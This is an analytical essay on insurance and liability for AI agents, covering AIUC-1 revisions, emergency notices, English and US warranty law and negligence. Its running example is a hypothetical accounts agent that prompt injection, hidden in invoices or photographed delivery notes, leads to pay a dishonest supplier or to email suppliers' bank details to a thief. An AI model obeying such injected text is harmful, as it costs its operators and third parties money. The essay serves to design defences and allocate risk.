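According to Sensiba, AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter to keep up with AI capabilities, research and real incidents. The first revision of 2026 partly reorganized existing requirements. AIUC merged the requirement to document approvals of system changes into a broader one on accountability, and the requirement to share transparency reports into one on transparency policy. The second-quarter revision focused on MCP security, agents' permissions and third-party risk, according to an online wiki page about AIUC-1. The July release recommends that companies review their rules for detecting malicious inputs every quarter. A company that reviews its rules only quarterly could take three months to consider an attack published the day after a review.

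Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate backed by the UK government, changes roughly once a year, and companies renew it annually. Its wording can stay stable partly because one rule says companies must install software makers' fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days of release. The list of required fixes therefore grows without anyone rewriting the scheme.

The security rules for companies that handle payment cards change more slowly. After a major revision, the previous version typically remains active for another 12 to 18 months, according to PCI SSC's *How does an organization maintain compliance when a standard changes?* The period depends on how much has changed and how the changes affect the companies. Version 4.0 appeared in March 2022, but some of its requirements became mandatory only in March 2025.

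Formal standards are even slower. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a three-year certification cycle for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with a full audit in the first year and reviews of system changes in the next two. The European standards for high-risk AI were requested in 2023, and all but one were still missing in October 2026.

The law firm Steptoe reports that the European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for providers' plans to monitor AI systems after release. It must instead issue guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. The Commission can revise guidance more easily than binding law, but providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may have only three months to study the guidance before the rules for those systems apply on December 2.

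A slow process gives critics time to find mistakes and companies time to budget. Sensiba says that AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the research organization MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and that more than 250 security leaders support it. But a three-month cycle leaves little time to find out whether a new control works before the next revision. Zeltser writes that a new certification needs several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask, and that AIUC-1 is only starting this process.

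Revising an insurance policy's requirements once a year seems often enough, provided the insurer can respond to urgent attacks between revisions. The insurer can add accepted methods at any time, because a new option does not put anyone in breach. It should give notice before removing a method, since a wholesaler may have just paid to install it.

### Which changes call for a new test

AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable" of altering the risk, the effectiveness of a relevant control, the operating envelope, or an earlier finding about the deployment. The table summarizes AIUC's ten groups of examples and applies them to the accounts agent.

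| Change on AIUC's list | Example for the accounts agent | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider or safety settings | The developer replaces the model overnight | The developer |
| Instructions, information sources or filters | An employee rewrites the payment rules | The wholesaler |
| Data and its sensitivity | Suppliers start sending photographs of invoices | The wholesaler, if anyone looks |
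| Tools and connected systems | The agent gains an instant-payment tool | The wholesaler |
| Permissions and limits | The limit per payment rises to $25,000 | The wholesaler |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent starts passing disputes to a second agent | Whoever configured it |
| Monitoring and human oversight | The clerk who handles referred payments leaves | The wholesaler |
| Hosting and critical suppliers | The agent's provider moves to another cloud company | The provider |
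| Scale, location or intended use | The wholesaler opens a branch in Canada | The wholesaler |
| Threats, incidents, performance or new abilities | Researchers publish a new way to hide text | Outsiders |

The list is a good guide to what a company should watch, but it would be a poor insurance clause. An agent's memory changes whenever it saves a note, and the threats change almost daily. The words "reasonably capable" exclude most of these changes, but the two sides may disagree after a loss about which ones. AIUC also calls its list non-exhaustive, so a wholesaler could not be sure it had reported everything. The insurer should give each policy a short, closed list of changes to report. A full test once a year would catch small changes that matter only in combination, such as ten minor edits to the agent's instructions.

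A material change does not always require repeating every test. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment where the company can show which parts of the deployment the change does not affect. It also suggests recording each system's status, with "due for reassessment" as one option. An insurer should adopt that category, because an agent waiting for a test is not necessarily unfit.

### A silent update, a new tool and a new attack

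Suppose the developer replaces the accounts agent's model without telling anyone. The payment system still blocks unapproved accounts because that protection does not depend on the model, so a tester need not test it again. But the new model may change how the agent responds to hidden text and handles genuine invoices, so both need a new test.

The wholesaler first has to notice the update. It should use a fixed model version if the developer offers one, and have the execution record include the version used for each task. It could also run 50 hidden-text scenarios each week on a copy of the agent. If an update raised the attack success rate from 0.4% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in the 50 scenarios would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Without an update, the chance would still be about 18%, so one success should lead to a fuller test, not a shutdown. These figures assume that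 the scenarios are independent.

A fair condition would start the wholesaler's deadline when it learns of the update, or when reasonable checks would have revealed it. The developer is better placed to warn of updates, and AIUC wants authorities and industry to work toward consistent notices of them. Tools can also change without notice. AIUC-1 lists monitoring MCP tools' definitions for unauthorized changes after approval, but only as an optional measure.

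When the wholesaler itself gives the agent an instant-payment tool, it takes the agent outside its approved operating envelope. AIUC says the company should then revisit its decision to deploy before expanding the agent's use. The wholesaler needs no grace period because it can wait to add the tool. The tester should try to pay a stranger through the new tool and check whether both tools share one daily cap. If each has its own cap of $50,000, the largest possible daily loss has doubled, even though nobody raised a limit.

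A newly published attack is a reason to recheck a deployment, even though nothing inside it has changed. Suppose researchers show that faint text in a photographed delivery note can cause an agent to treat the goods as delivered. The wholesaler should check whether its agent reads photographs. If it does, the wholesaler should assume that the attack works and trace what could happen next. A stranger still could not receive money, but a dishonest supplier on the approved list could be paid for chairs it never sent. Until better protection is available, a clerk could compare photographed notes with the goods in the warehouse.

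### Deadlines tied to known exploitation

A condition that required a response to every published weakness would be impossible to meet. Researchers report many thousands of new software vulnerabilities every year, far more than a small company could review. Attackers exploit only a small share of them, and only a few of those would affect software that a furniture wholesaler uses.

Short deadlines should therefore apply mainly to weaknesses that attackers are known to be using. CISA took this approach in a 2021 directive that required federal agencies to fix the vulnerabilities in its catalog of known exploited flaws, generally within two weeks for recent ones. Other weaknesses could wait for the company's ordinary maintenance.

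This pattern applies to conventional software flaws, and attackers may use a larger share of prompt injection techniques than of these flaws. Vulnerability catalogs also may not list a new wording for a hidden instruction, so the insurer would need other evidence, such as warnings from developers, incident reports and its own claims. If three customers lose money to photographed delivery notes in a week, the insurer may be the first to notice that the losses are related.

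Waiting for known exploitation also means waiting until somebody has been attacked. This is a serious drawback when an attacker can send one email to thousands of companies with similar agents. For an agent that can make irreversible payments, a public demonstration of an attack that works against the same product should be enough to trigger the deadline.

### References to a standard "as amended"

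An insurer can keep a policy short by requiring the wholesaler to comply with an outside standard "as amended". If the standard changes four times during the year, the parties have to decide whether a loss in October falls under the version from the start of the policy, the version from the wholesaler's last test, or the latest one. A policy that names a standard without mentioning amendments is no clearer, because the wholesaler could argue that it agreed only to the version it had read, while the insurer could argue that the requirement was meant to protect against current attacks.

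Even renumbering a requirement can make a policy unclear. The old AIUC-1 requirement to share transparency reports, E014, is now part of E017, which is optional. If a policy written before the merger required compliance with E014, the wholesaler might not know whether it still had to share the reports.

Legislatures face stricter limits than insurers when they refer to outside standards. A US federal regulation that incorporates an outside publication adopts only the approved edition, not later revisions. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law once required doctors to rate injuries under the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association, a private body. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck this down because it let the association set the content of the law without adequate limits. The legislature then passed a replacement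 that specified one edition. A state that wrote "AIUC-1 as amended" into a statute could face the same objection, although other courts may set different limits.

A private contract is different because both sides consent to it, and marine insurance is a close precedent. Under the 1995 *Institute Time Clauses – Hulls*, a standard policy for ships, the owner must meet seaworthiness requirements set by the ship's classification society, the private body that inspects it, by the dates the society sets. An owner can therefore be bound by a requirement that did not exist when the insurance began. UK legislation also lets motor insurers limit cover in some cases when the owner of a self-driving car fails to install a safety-critical update.

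No reported decision appears to settle how far this reasoning extends to AI standards. A classification society usually inspects a particular ship and tells its owner what to repair, whereas a revision of AIUC-1 applies to everyone and may require work that a particular agent does not need. AIUC also designs insurance policies, so a stricter standard could reduce claims on a product it helps to sell. English courts have restricted comparable powers. In *Paragon Finance plc v Nash* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that a mortgage lender could not change interest rates dishonestly, for an improper purpose, capriciously or arbitrarily. An insurer that tightened its requirements to escape an expected claim might meet a similar objection, but *Paragon* would not help a wholesaler that merely found an update expensive.

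Clear drafting would avoid most of these disputes. The following paragraphs could be added to the illustrative clause for the accounts agent:

> 5. The company must meet the edition of the requirements attached to this policy. A later edition applies from the next renewal, unless the company adopts it sooner.
>
> 6. The insurer may send an emergency notice if attackers are using a method that could defeat a protection in paragraph 2. The notice must describe the method and at least one accepted response.
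>
> 7. Within 14 days of receiving the notice, the company must use an accepted response or stop the affected work.

The option to stop work matters when no repair exists yet. It also makes a shorter deadline reasonable in severe cases, since a company can usually switch off one function in three days even if it cannot replace it. The grace period also affects the premium. If an attack has a 0.1% chance each day of costing a customer $50,000, the expected loss per customer is about $700 over 14 days and $150 over three. An insurer with thousands of customers on the same model would have good reason to prefer three days.

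### One policy year

Suppose the wholesaler's policy starts on January 1, 2027, and the agent passes every test that day. On May 10, a security firm reports that thieves are using photographed delivery notes to deceive agents. The insurer sends an emergency notice on May 12, and the wholesaler receives it the same day. The wholesaler has until May 26 to either have a clerk check photographed notes or stop paying invoices that depend on them, but it does nothing. On June 3, a dishonest supplier uses the method to collect $38,000 for furniture it never delivered.

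The table shows whether the wholesaler has breached its duty on the day of the loss, with two earlier dates for comparison. It does not show how a breach affects the claim.

| Date of loss | Duty at the start only | Continuing duty with no grace period | Continuing duty with 14 days from notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 11 | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| May 20 | No breach | Breach | No breach |
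| June 3 | No breach | Breach | Breach |

The start-only duty would let the wholesaler ignore the attack until it renewed its policy in January 2028. The continuing duty with no grace period would put it in breach on May 11, a day after the report and a day before its insurer notified it. The notice period avoids both results, but it makes the deadline depend on when the wholesaler receives the notice. If the email had gone to a former employee and nobody had opened it until May 21, the wholesaler could argue that its deadline was June 4, the day after the loss. The policy should therefore name a contact and a backup, and specify when a notice counts as received.

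## Whether a breach should cost the deployer its insurance

A wholesaler that ignores an emergency notice has breached its policy, but the breach alone does not determine what happens to its claim. The insurer might cancel the whole policy, refuse only that claim, or pay in full and charge more next year. A small company's survival after a theft could depend on which of these the insurer chooses.

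### What insurers now cover and exclude

Insurers have only begun to say which AI losses they will pay for. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material available up to May 2026. In 969 of the 1,430 combinations (68%), they found no relevant position or too little evidence of one. Insurers appeared to cover the threat in 53% of the other 461 combinations and to exclude it in 20%, and the rest were unclear. The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers counted marketing claims as cover and did not examine signed policies.

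The products that do cover AI tend to specialize. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, mainly covers declining accuracy, or "model drift". AIUC and another specialist, Armilla, offer broader liability cover for agents that fail. This coverage does not closely match the incidents that occur. Seven products covered model drift, but a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found none caused by it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

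Other insurers are withdrawing. Verisk, which owns ISO, issued the general liability exclusions that took effect in January 2026, and any US insurer that uses ISO's forms can add them. Leung and colleagues found that the published wording directly excludes only three of the 55 threats, but they expect the exclusions to reach further in practice. A separate exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to 39 of the 55.

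The Verisk exclusions would not normally affect the wholesaler's claim for its own stolen money, which belongs under a crime or cyber policy. The dispute under such a policy might be over whether hidden text in an invoice counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that before selling a policy, an insurer should ask what authority the agent has, which systems it can change, and what controls and approvals apply. There is much less public information about what happens if one of those controls later lapses, and ElevenLabs' announcement of its insurance policy didn't include any.

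Insurers already have standard wording they could use. The Court of Appeal's *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025) describes a model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association with a blank space for "critical information". Whatever the insurer writes there must be true when the policy starts, or the insurer does not have to pay. The insurer could write that the payment system blocks unapproved accounts, but this would not oblige the wholesaler to keep the block on.

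### Five remedies for one theft

Suppose the wholesaler's policy requires an employee to compare a sample of payments with delivery notes every Friday, to catch goal drift. The employee leaves at the end of February, and nobody does the reviews again until April. On Tuesday, March 16, a dishonest supplier on the approved list sends four invoices with hidden text. The agent pays $40,000 within an hour despite the missing delivery notes. The supplier withdraws the money that afternoon. The wholesaler also has unrelated insured losses of $15,000 in January and $12,000 in May.

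The harshest remedy is to treat the policy as void from the start. The insurer would owe nothing for any of the three losses and could ask for the January payment back. Insurers mostly use this remedy when a company gave them wrong or incomplete information before the policy began. *Duty of fair presentation in action* (Wakefield, 2026) describes a recent English example, in which a scrap metal dealer lost its liability policy because it had not disclosed several cargo fires. If the company made an honest mistake, an English insurer can void the policy only if it would have refused to insure the company at all had it known the facts.

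The insurer could instead suspend cover until the wholesaler repairs the breach. It would then pay for the January and May losses but not the March loss, whatever caused it.

A milder rule lets the insurer refuse only losses related to the breach. A review on Friday could not have stopped a theft that was over by Tuesday afternoon, so the insurer would pay the full $40,000.

Under a fourth remedy, the insurer pays part of the claim. If it charged a $6,000 premium but would have charged $8,000 for an agent without weekly reviews, it received three-quarters of the proper premium, so it pays three-quarters of the $40,000 claim, or $30,000. English law uses this formula for some honest mistakes on insurance applications, and a policy could extend it to later lapses.

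The mildest remedy is a higher premium. The insurer pays every claim and collects the extra premium for the month without reviews, about $170.

| Remedy | January loss ($15,000) | March theft ($40,000) | May loss ($12,000) | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy void from the start | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cover suspended until repair | $15,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Refusal only for related losses | $15,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $67,000 |
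| Reduced payment | $15,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $57,000 |
| Higher premium | $15,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $67,000, less about $170 |

Here, a reduced payment costs the wholesaler $10,000 even though the missing reviews made no difference to the theft. If they had caused it, the wholesaler would much prefer a reduced payment to a refusal.

### Sections 10 and 11 of the Insurance Act

English law now suspends cover during a breach, except for losses unrelated to the breach. The old rule was much harsher. In a 1786 case that the Court of Appeal retells, the owner had promised that a ship would leave Liverpool with 50 crew. It left with 46, picked up six more in Anglesey, and was lost later in the voyage. The insurer did not have to pay, even though the ship had more than enough crew when it was lost.

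Section 10 of the Insurance Act 2015, *Breach of warranty*, replaced that rule with one that suspends cover only until the breach is remedied, so taking on the extra crew in Anglesey would now restore the cover. But on its own, section 10 would still let an insurer refuse to pay for a loss that happened during the breach and had nothing to do with it.

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* deals with that problem. The insurer must pay if the insured shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The Act's official notes give the example of a flooded building whose owner had not fitted the required window lock. A lock would not have kept the water out, so the insurer should pay.

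The word "could" favors the insurer because, under the notes, the breach need not have caused the loss. Suppose the wholesaler had promised an automatic check that pauses the agent after two payments without delivery notes, but did not run it. If the check had been running on March 16, the supplier would have received $20,000 instead of $40,000. The wholesaler cannot say that the missing check made no difference, so the insurer can refuse the entire $40,000, including the $20,000 that would have been lost even with the check.

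The wholesaler also has the burden of proof. It would have to use its execution record to prove when the agent read the hidden text and how quickly the money left. A company that was not monitoring its agent may well have no such record.

### Terms that define the risk as a whole

Section 11 does not protect an insured that breaches a term "defining the risk as a whole". According to the notes, a ban on using a vehicle commercially is likely to be such a term. If an owner insures a car for private use and then hires it out, the insurer need not pay for damage to it, even damage that happens while it is parked overnight between hires.

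Beyond such examples, the phrase is unclear. It came up in a dispute over the *Teras Lyza*, an offshore rig that capsized in June 2018 on its way from Vietnam to Taiwan. The bank OCBC claimed $56 million from the insurers under a policy governed by English law. Two English barristers gave the Singapore High Court (2025) opposing opinions on section 11. One thought that a term defined the risk as a whole if it affected the insurer's overall assessment. On that view, section 11 would apply only to utterly irrelevant breaches, such as a missing sprinkler system in a factory that a typhoon destroys. The other limited the phrase to fundamental restrictions, such as those on where the rig could go and what it could do there.

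The judge leaned toward the narrower meaning, which he found closer to the examples in the Law Commission report behind the Act. His remarks were not binding even in Singapore, because he had already found that nobody breached a warranty. CPB Law's *Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd v Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd* points out that they do not bind English courts either. The bank then lost on appeal because, as the Singapore Court of Appeal held in *Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd and others v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp* (2026), it had not proved that a peril of the sea caused the capsize, or that recovery and repair would have cost more than the rig's insured value. The appeal judges agreed that nobody breached a warranty and expressly took no view on the meaning of "risk as a whole".

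The narrower meaning is more convincing. Insurers ask for most defenses because those defenses affect how they assess the risk, so under the broader meaning section 11 would apply to very few terms. On the narrower view, the accounts agent's basic task probably defines the risk as a whole, since an insurer that agreed to cover supplier payments should not have to pay for an agent that trades shares. A weekly review does not define the risk in this way, because it is only a precaution against certain losses.

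An insurer might try to avoid section 11 by covering only "agents that receive a weekly review". That may not work, because according to the notes, a term's purpose should be judged objectively and section 11 can apply to exclusions too.

A general promise that the agent will be "reasonably fit" is riskier for the wholesaler. Section 11 applies to terms that reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. General fitness reduces the risk of almost every loss, so the insurer could argue that section 11 does not apply. If that argument succeeded, the wholesaler would face a harsh remedy for breaching a vague duty.

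### One clause or several

The High Court's *MOK v Argo* (2024) raises another drafting problem. MOK, an oil trader, had insured a cargo of gasoline blended with methanol for $7.5 million. About nine tonnes of water got into the cargo during loading in Oman, the blend began to separate, and the authorities in Yemen rejected it. The policy required a surveyor to inspect the ship's tanks and the port's pipelines and certify that they were clean. The surveyor had checked the pipelines adequately but did not certify them until March 2023, almost six years later.

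MOK argued that a missing certificate could not have let water into the cargo. The judge replied that section 11 concerns the whole term, not the part the insured breached. The term required an inspection as well as a certificate, and inspections reduce the risk of contamination, so section 11 did not help MOK.

The judge's remarks on section 11 were not binding, because MOK's claim had already failed for other reasons, though HSF Kramer's *First case on section 11 Insurance Act 2015* treats the case as the first decision on the section. The judge also had no evidence of when the certificate was due, so she could not tell whether the loss came before or after the breach. Her reading is also debatable, because "the non-compliance with the term" in section 11 could just as naturally mean what the insured actually failed to do.

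But if other courts follow her, a claim could depend on how the clause is laid out. Paragraph 2 of the illustrative clause for the accounts agent contains three defenses: limits on its access, a block on unapproved payments and a weekly review. If the paragraph is a single term, the insurer could argue that the term as a whole reduces the risk of theft by prompt injection. It could then refuse to pay the $40,000 because the wholesaler missed reviews, even though those reviews would not have prevented the theft. If each defense is a separate term, the wholesaler should win. A policy that requires both a test and a certificate has the same weakness, because a wholesaler whose agent passed every test could lose a claim over late paperwork.

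### The cold store and its customer

The leading decision on warranties under the Act is *Lonham*, which binds lower courts. D&S Storage ran a cold store and paid £1,975 a year for liability insurance. It had promised its insurer, Lonham, that it would trade on standard industry terms, which limited its liability to £250 per tonne. But D&S never made those terms part of its contract with Scotbeef, a customer that stored meat there. More than 102 tonnes of the meat went moldy, and Scotbeef claimed £395,588. Under the standard terms, D&S would have owed about £25,600.

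The Court of Appeal held that Lonham owed nothing. D&S had broken a promise about its future conduct, so section 10 suspended the cover. The court dismissed section 11 in a single sentence. The missing terms had nothing to do with the mold, but their absence made D&S's liability about 15 times larger, and the insurer had set its premium assuming that the limit applied.

Whether a breach is related to a loss can therefore depend on how one describes the loss. The missed reviews look irrelevant if the wholesaler's March loss was "a theft by hidden text", but closely related if it was "four payments without delivery notes", because the reviews were meant to find such payments. The timing of the theft should still protect the wholesaler's claim under section 11, but a claim for a fraud spread over several weeks would be much harder to defend.

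Under *Lonham*, the wording of a promise also matters. If the wholesaler honestly but mistakenly writes on its application that it reviews payments weekly, the insurer may only be able to reduce the payout. If the policy says that the wholesaler will review them weekly, a lapse suspends the cover. The Act forbids insurers to convert application answers into warranties, but two textbooks that the court quotes differ on whether a policy can still contain specific warranties about present facts.

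Business insurers can replace sections 10 and 11 with harsher terms if they make the effect of those terms clear and draw them to the customer's attention beforehand. The policy in *MOK* included a statement that breaching a warranty would "in normal circumstances" void the policy. The judge thought this wording was too vague to displace the Act.

### The yacht with expired fire tags

American marine insurance can be far stricter. After the US Supreme Court upheld the policy's choice of law in February 2024, the dispute over the grounded yacht went back to a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania. The owner had promised to keep the fire equipment in good working order, including "certification/tagging" as necessary. The tags on two extinguishers and a built-in system had expired in May 2015. When the yacht ran aground in June 2019, there was no fire.

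In July 2024, the judge declared the policy void, and the owner recovered none of its $550,000 of property cover. Under the policy's terms, a breach of warranty voided it from the start, and marine law required strict compliance even when the broken promise was unrelated to the loss. No appeal decision appears to have been reported.

Under section 11, the owner would probably have won, because an expired tag cannot make a yacht run aground. New York's rule for other kinds of insurance is also milder than its marine rule. A breach defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury within the coverage". If a policy covers distinct kinds of loss, the breach affects only the kind the warranty relates to. A New York wholesaler would therefore be safer if its policy listed theft by prompt injection and losses caused by drift separately, rather than covering "AI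 losses" as a single kind.

The marine rule is a poor model for AI agents. Its traditional justification is that insurers have great difficulty assessing a ship's condition themselves. But an insurer can inspect an agent's settings and logs from its own office whenever the wholesaler allows.

### Cyber claims over missing defenses

Cyber insurers have refused to pay because of missing defenses, but few of these disputes have produced a ruling. In *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health System*, a California hospital group had left the records of about 32,500 patients accessible on the internet. Columbia funded a settlement of about $4.1 million, then sued to recover the money under an exclusion for failing to maintain the security measures described in the insurance application. In July 2015, a federal judge dismissed the suit because the policy required the parties to try mediation first, so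 he did not decide whether the exclusion applied.

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, stated on its application to Travelers that it used multifactor authentication. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers alleged that only the firewall had this protection and asked a court to cancel the policy. The company agreed to the cancellation that August. *Travelers v. International Control Services* shows that an insurer can obtain the harshest remedy within weeks, but it sets no precedent because the parties settled.

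In February 2024, ransomware disabled most of the city of Hamilton, Ontario's network, and the city's costs exceeded C$18 million. Its insurer denied a claim of about C$5 million because the city had not fully introduced multifactor authentication. The policy excluded losses for which the missing authentication was the root cause. This test is fairer than the one in the yacht case because it at least requires a connection between the missing defense and the loss.

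These disputes mostly concerned multifactor authentication, which a company either has on a given system or does not. Defenses for AI agents would cause more disputes, because a prompt injection filter can be running and still not be good enough.

### Do harsher remedies make companies more careful?

The best argument for a harsh remedy is that insurance can make people careless. Suppose a monitoring system costs a wholesaler $3,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The system prevents $4,000 of expected losses a year, so it is worth buying. But if the insurer pays every claim whether or not the system is in place, the wholesaler saves $3,000 a year by doing without it.

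Insurers would give companies enough reason to buy a monitoring system by refusing only the claims for losses it would have prevented. Without the system, 5 companies in 100 would have a loss each year, and the system would have prevented 4 of the 5. A company without monitoring would therefore face an expected cost of $4,000 in refused claims, which is more than the system's $3,000 price. Refusing all five claims would raise that cost only to $5,000. This harsher rule would add little incentive and would leave one company in 100 without cover for a loss it could not have prevented.

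This calculation assumes that the insurer can prove which losses the system would have prevented. If it could prove only half of them, the expected cost would fall to $2,000, and the wholesaler would again save money by skipping the monitoring. This is a serious objection to a remedy based on causation, but it can be met by requiring a wholesaler that has not kept its execution record to prove that the breach was harmless.

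Harsh remedies also deter only breaches that a company knows about. Hamilton had a lot to lose, and D&S believed that the industry terms applied. These examples show that the threat of losing cover is not enough to ensure compliance, though they cannot show how many other companies complied because of it.

The more controls a strict policy requires, the less reliable its cover becomes. AIUC-1 has 65 mandatory controls. If each worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, all 65 would work at once only 52% of the time (0.99^65). Failures tend to occur together, so the real figure would be higher. Still, a wholesaler that had to keep every control working at every moment might be uninsured for much of the year without knowing it, and would get little for its premium if the policy excluded most of its mistakes.

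### When the victim is someone else

If the insurer refuses to pay for the wholesaler's stolen money, the wholesaler bears the consequences of its own lapse. But if the agent leaks a supplier's bank details and a thief empties the account, the loss falls on a supplier that had no say in the weekly reviews. If the wholesaler cannot pay, the supplier may depend on the wholesaler's insurance.

Scotbeef was in this position. D&S went into liquidation during the lawsuit, and English law allowed Scotbeef to claim directly from D&S's insurer, Lonham, but only for what D&S could have claimed. Because D&S had broken its promise, Scotbeef got nothing from Lonham.

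British motor insurance treats victims better. Drivers must have insurance for injuries to other people, and under section 148 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, the insurer cannot refuse a victim's claim by relying on a policy term about the condition of the vehicle. If a driver breaches such a term by driving on worn tires and hits a pedestrian, the insurer still pays the pedestrian and can then recover the money from the driver.

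The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 applies a similar approach to software. When a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer normally has to compensate the people injured. The policy can exclude the insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted directly from a failure to install an update that the insured knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the car would be unsafe without it. The insurer must still compensate victims who aren't insured under the policy, but may then recover the money from the person who failed to install the update.

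This is close to what an AI agent needs. It separates the deployer's own losses from other people's, requires the loss to be directly connected to the missing defense, and does not penalize a deployer for missing an update it had no reason to know about. The wholesaler would lose its own claim if it ignored a warning about a flaw in its payment software and a thief exploited that flaw, but suppliers harmed by the same attack would still receive compensation.

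The comparison has limits. Motor insurers can spread the cost of careless drivers across all drivers because motor insurance is compulsory, but nobody has to insure an AI agent. If a law made insurers pay victims despite every breach, some insurers might raise their prices or leave the market, and some deployers would go without cover. The right to recover from the wholesaler is worth little if the wholesaler is bankrupt. And most accidents an accounts agent could cause are financial, so the case for protecting victims is weaker than it is for a pedestrian with a broken leg.

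An insurer could still offer this protection voluntarily, up to a fixed amount. Large customers might demand it before letting a supplier's agent handle their data. If lawmakers ever make insurance compulsory for agents that can injure people or expose many people's records, they should copy the motor rule.

### A remedy for the accounts agent

The best default is to let the insurer refuse only the part of a loss that the breach caused. The following paragraphs would complete the illustrative clause:

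> 8. Each requirement in this clause, including each lettered item in paragraph 2, is a separate term. If the company breaches one, the insurer may reduce its payment by the amount of the loss that compliance would have prevented.
>
> 9. The insurer must prove that amount. If the company has not kept the execution record that paragraph 4 requires, the company must instead prove how much of the loss would have happened anyway.
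>
> 10. The insurer may not use paragraph 8 against anyone outside the company who has a valid claim against the company, up to $250,000. The insurer may recover from the company whatever it could otherwise have refused to pay.

The insurer would pay the full $40,000 for the March theft, because the missed Friday reviews made no difference. It would pay $20,000 if the company had instead switched off the check that pauses the agent after two unexplained payments. It would pay nothing for the $38,000 that a dishonest supplier took with photographed delivery notes three weeks after an emergency notice, because either accepted response to the notice would have prevented the loss.

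The clause is more generous to the wholesaler than sections 10 and 11, so an English insurer could use it without the special warnings that harsher terms require. The clause does not cover lies, so if the wholesaler said in its application that the reviews were being done when it knew they were not, the insurer should still be able to cancel the policy from the start.

The remedy will be hardest to apply to goal drift. If an agent becomes a little less careful each week for two months, experts may disagree about when a reviewer would have noticed, and each week of difference could be worth thousands of dollars. The parties could agree in advance, for example, that a competent reviewer would have found the problem at the second weekly review. The estimate would be rough, but it would cost less than a trial over the date.

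## Whether missing defenses amount to negligence

An insurance clause can protect a supplier only if the supplier has a valid claim against the wholesaler, and outside a contract that usually means proving negligence. Suppose the wholesaler lets its accounts agent read the whole shared drive, and hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to email a file of suppliers' bank details to a thief. A sandbox restricted to the invoice folder would have kept the agent from reading that file. The suppliers will argue that the wholesaler was careless not to use one. They can win that argument much more easily if a law required the sandbox.

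### What a broken rule proves

A missing defense can prove conclusively that the wholesaler was careless, create a presumption of carelessness that the wholesaler has to rebut, or count only as evidence of carelessness, depending on the rule and the court. In each case the suppliers must still show that the missing defense caused their loss.

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is conclusive proof of carelessness in most US states. The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. Judge Cardozo held that the unexcused lack of lights was negligence in itself and that a jury could not overlook it. If a state required sandboxes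 to protect outsiders' bank details, the suppliers could rely on the same doctrine and would not need an expert to explain what careful companies do.

California presumes negligence when someone breaches such a statute. The wholesaler could rebut that presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. It might succeed if a software update had switched the sandbox off without notice the night before. In Massachusetts, breaching a statute is only evidence of negligence, and New York courts treat breaches of city ordinances the same way.

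English law has no doctrine of negligence per se. Breaking a statute gives the victim a separate claim only if Parliament intended one, and otherwise the breach is at most evidence of negligence. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, for example, either side can use a driver's failure to follow the Highway Code to support its case, but the failure does not settle who was at fault. If a criminal court has already convicted the defendant, the civil court presumes that the defendant committed the offense unless the defendant proves otherwise.

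A private standard such as AIUC-1 is normally only evidence in either country, unless a law or contract makes it binding. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a guest fell over a balcony railing that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The Court of Appeal said the standard was not binding but was strong evidence of what professionals considered safe. An AI standard would carry less weight if experts disagreed about it. ETSI, the US agencies and AIUC all advise limiting an agent's access, so the suppliers would do better to cite that advice than an optional control that appears only in AIUC-1.

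The wholesaler's promises to its own insurer are weaker evidence of what other companies would do. They could help show that the wholesaler knew about a danger, although US federal courts do not allow anyone to prove negligence simply by showing that a person had or lacked insurance.

### The Hand formula

When no statute settles the question, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand expressed the problem as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

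B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose a leak would cost the suppliers $3 million in total. A sandbox costs $40,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a leak by three percentage points, which prevents an expected loss of $90,000 (0.03 × $3 million), so doing without it is careless. A monitor that costs $60,000 and reduces the chance by another half a percentage point prevents only $15,000 of expected loss, so a reasonable company could do without it.

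If a statute listed both defenses, the wholesaler would violate it by not having the monitor, and in a state with negligence per se, that violation could conclusively establish negligence. The list could also require too little. Moving the file of bank details off the shared drive might take an hour, so failing to do it would be careless under the formula, but a list is unlikely to mention it.

A defense's value also depends on which others are in place. In the invented figures below, the monitor is much more useful to a company without a sandbox.

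| Defenses | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Monitor only | $60,000 | 2.5% | $75,000 | $135,000 |
| Sandbox only | $40,000 | 2% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
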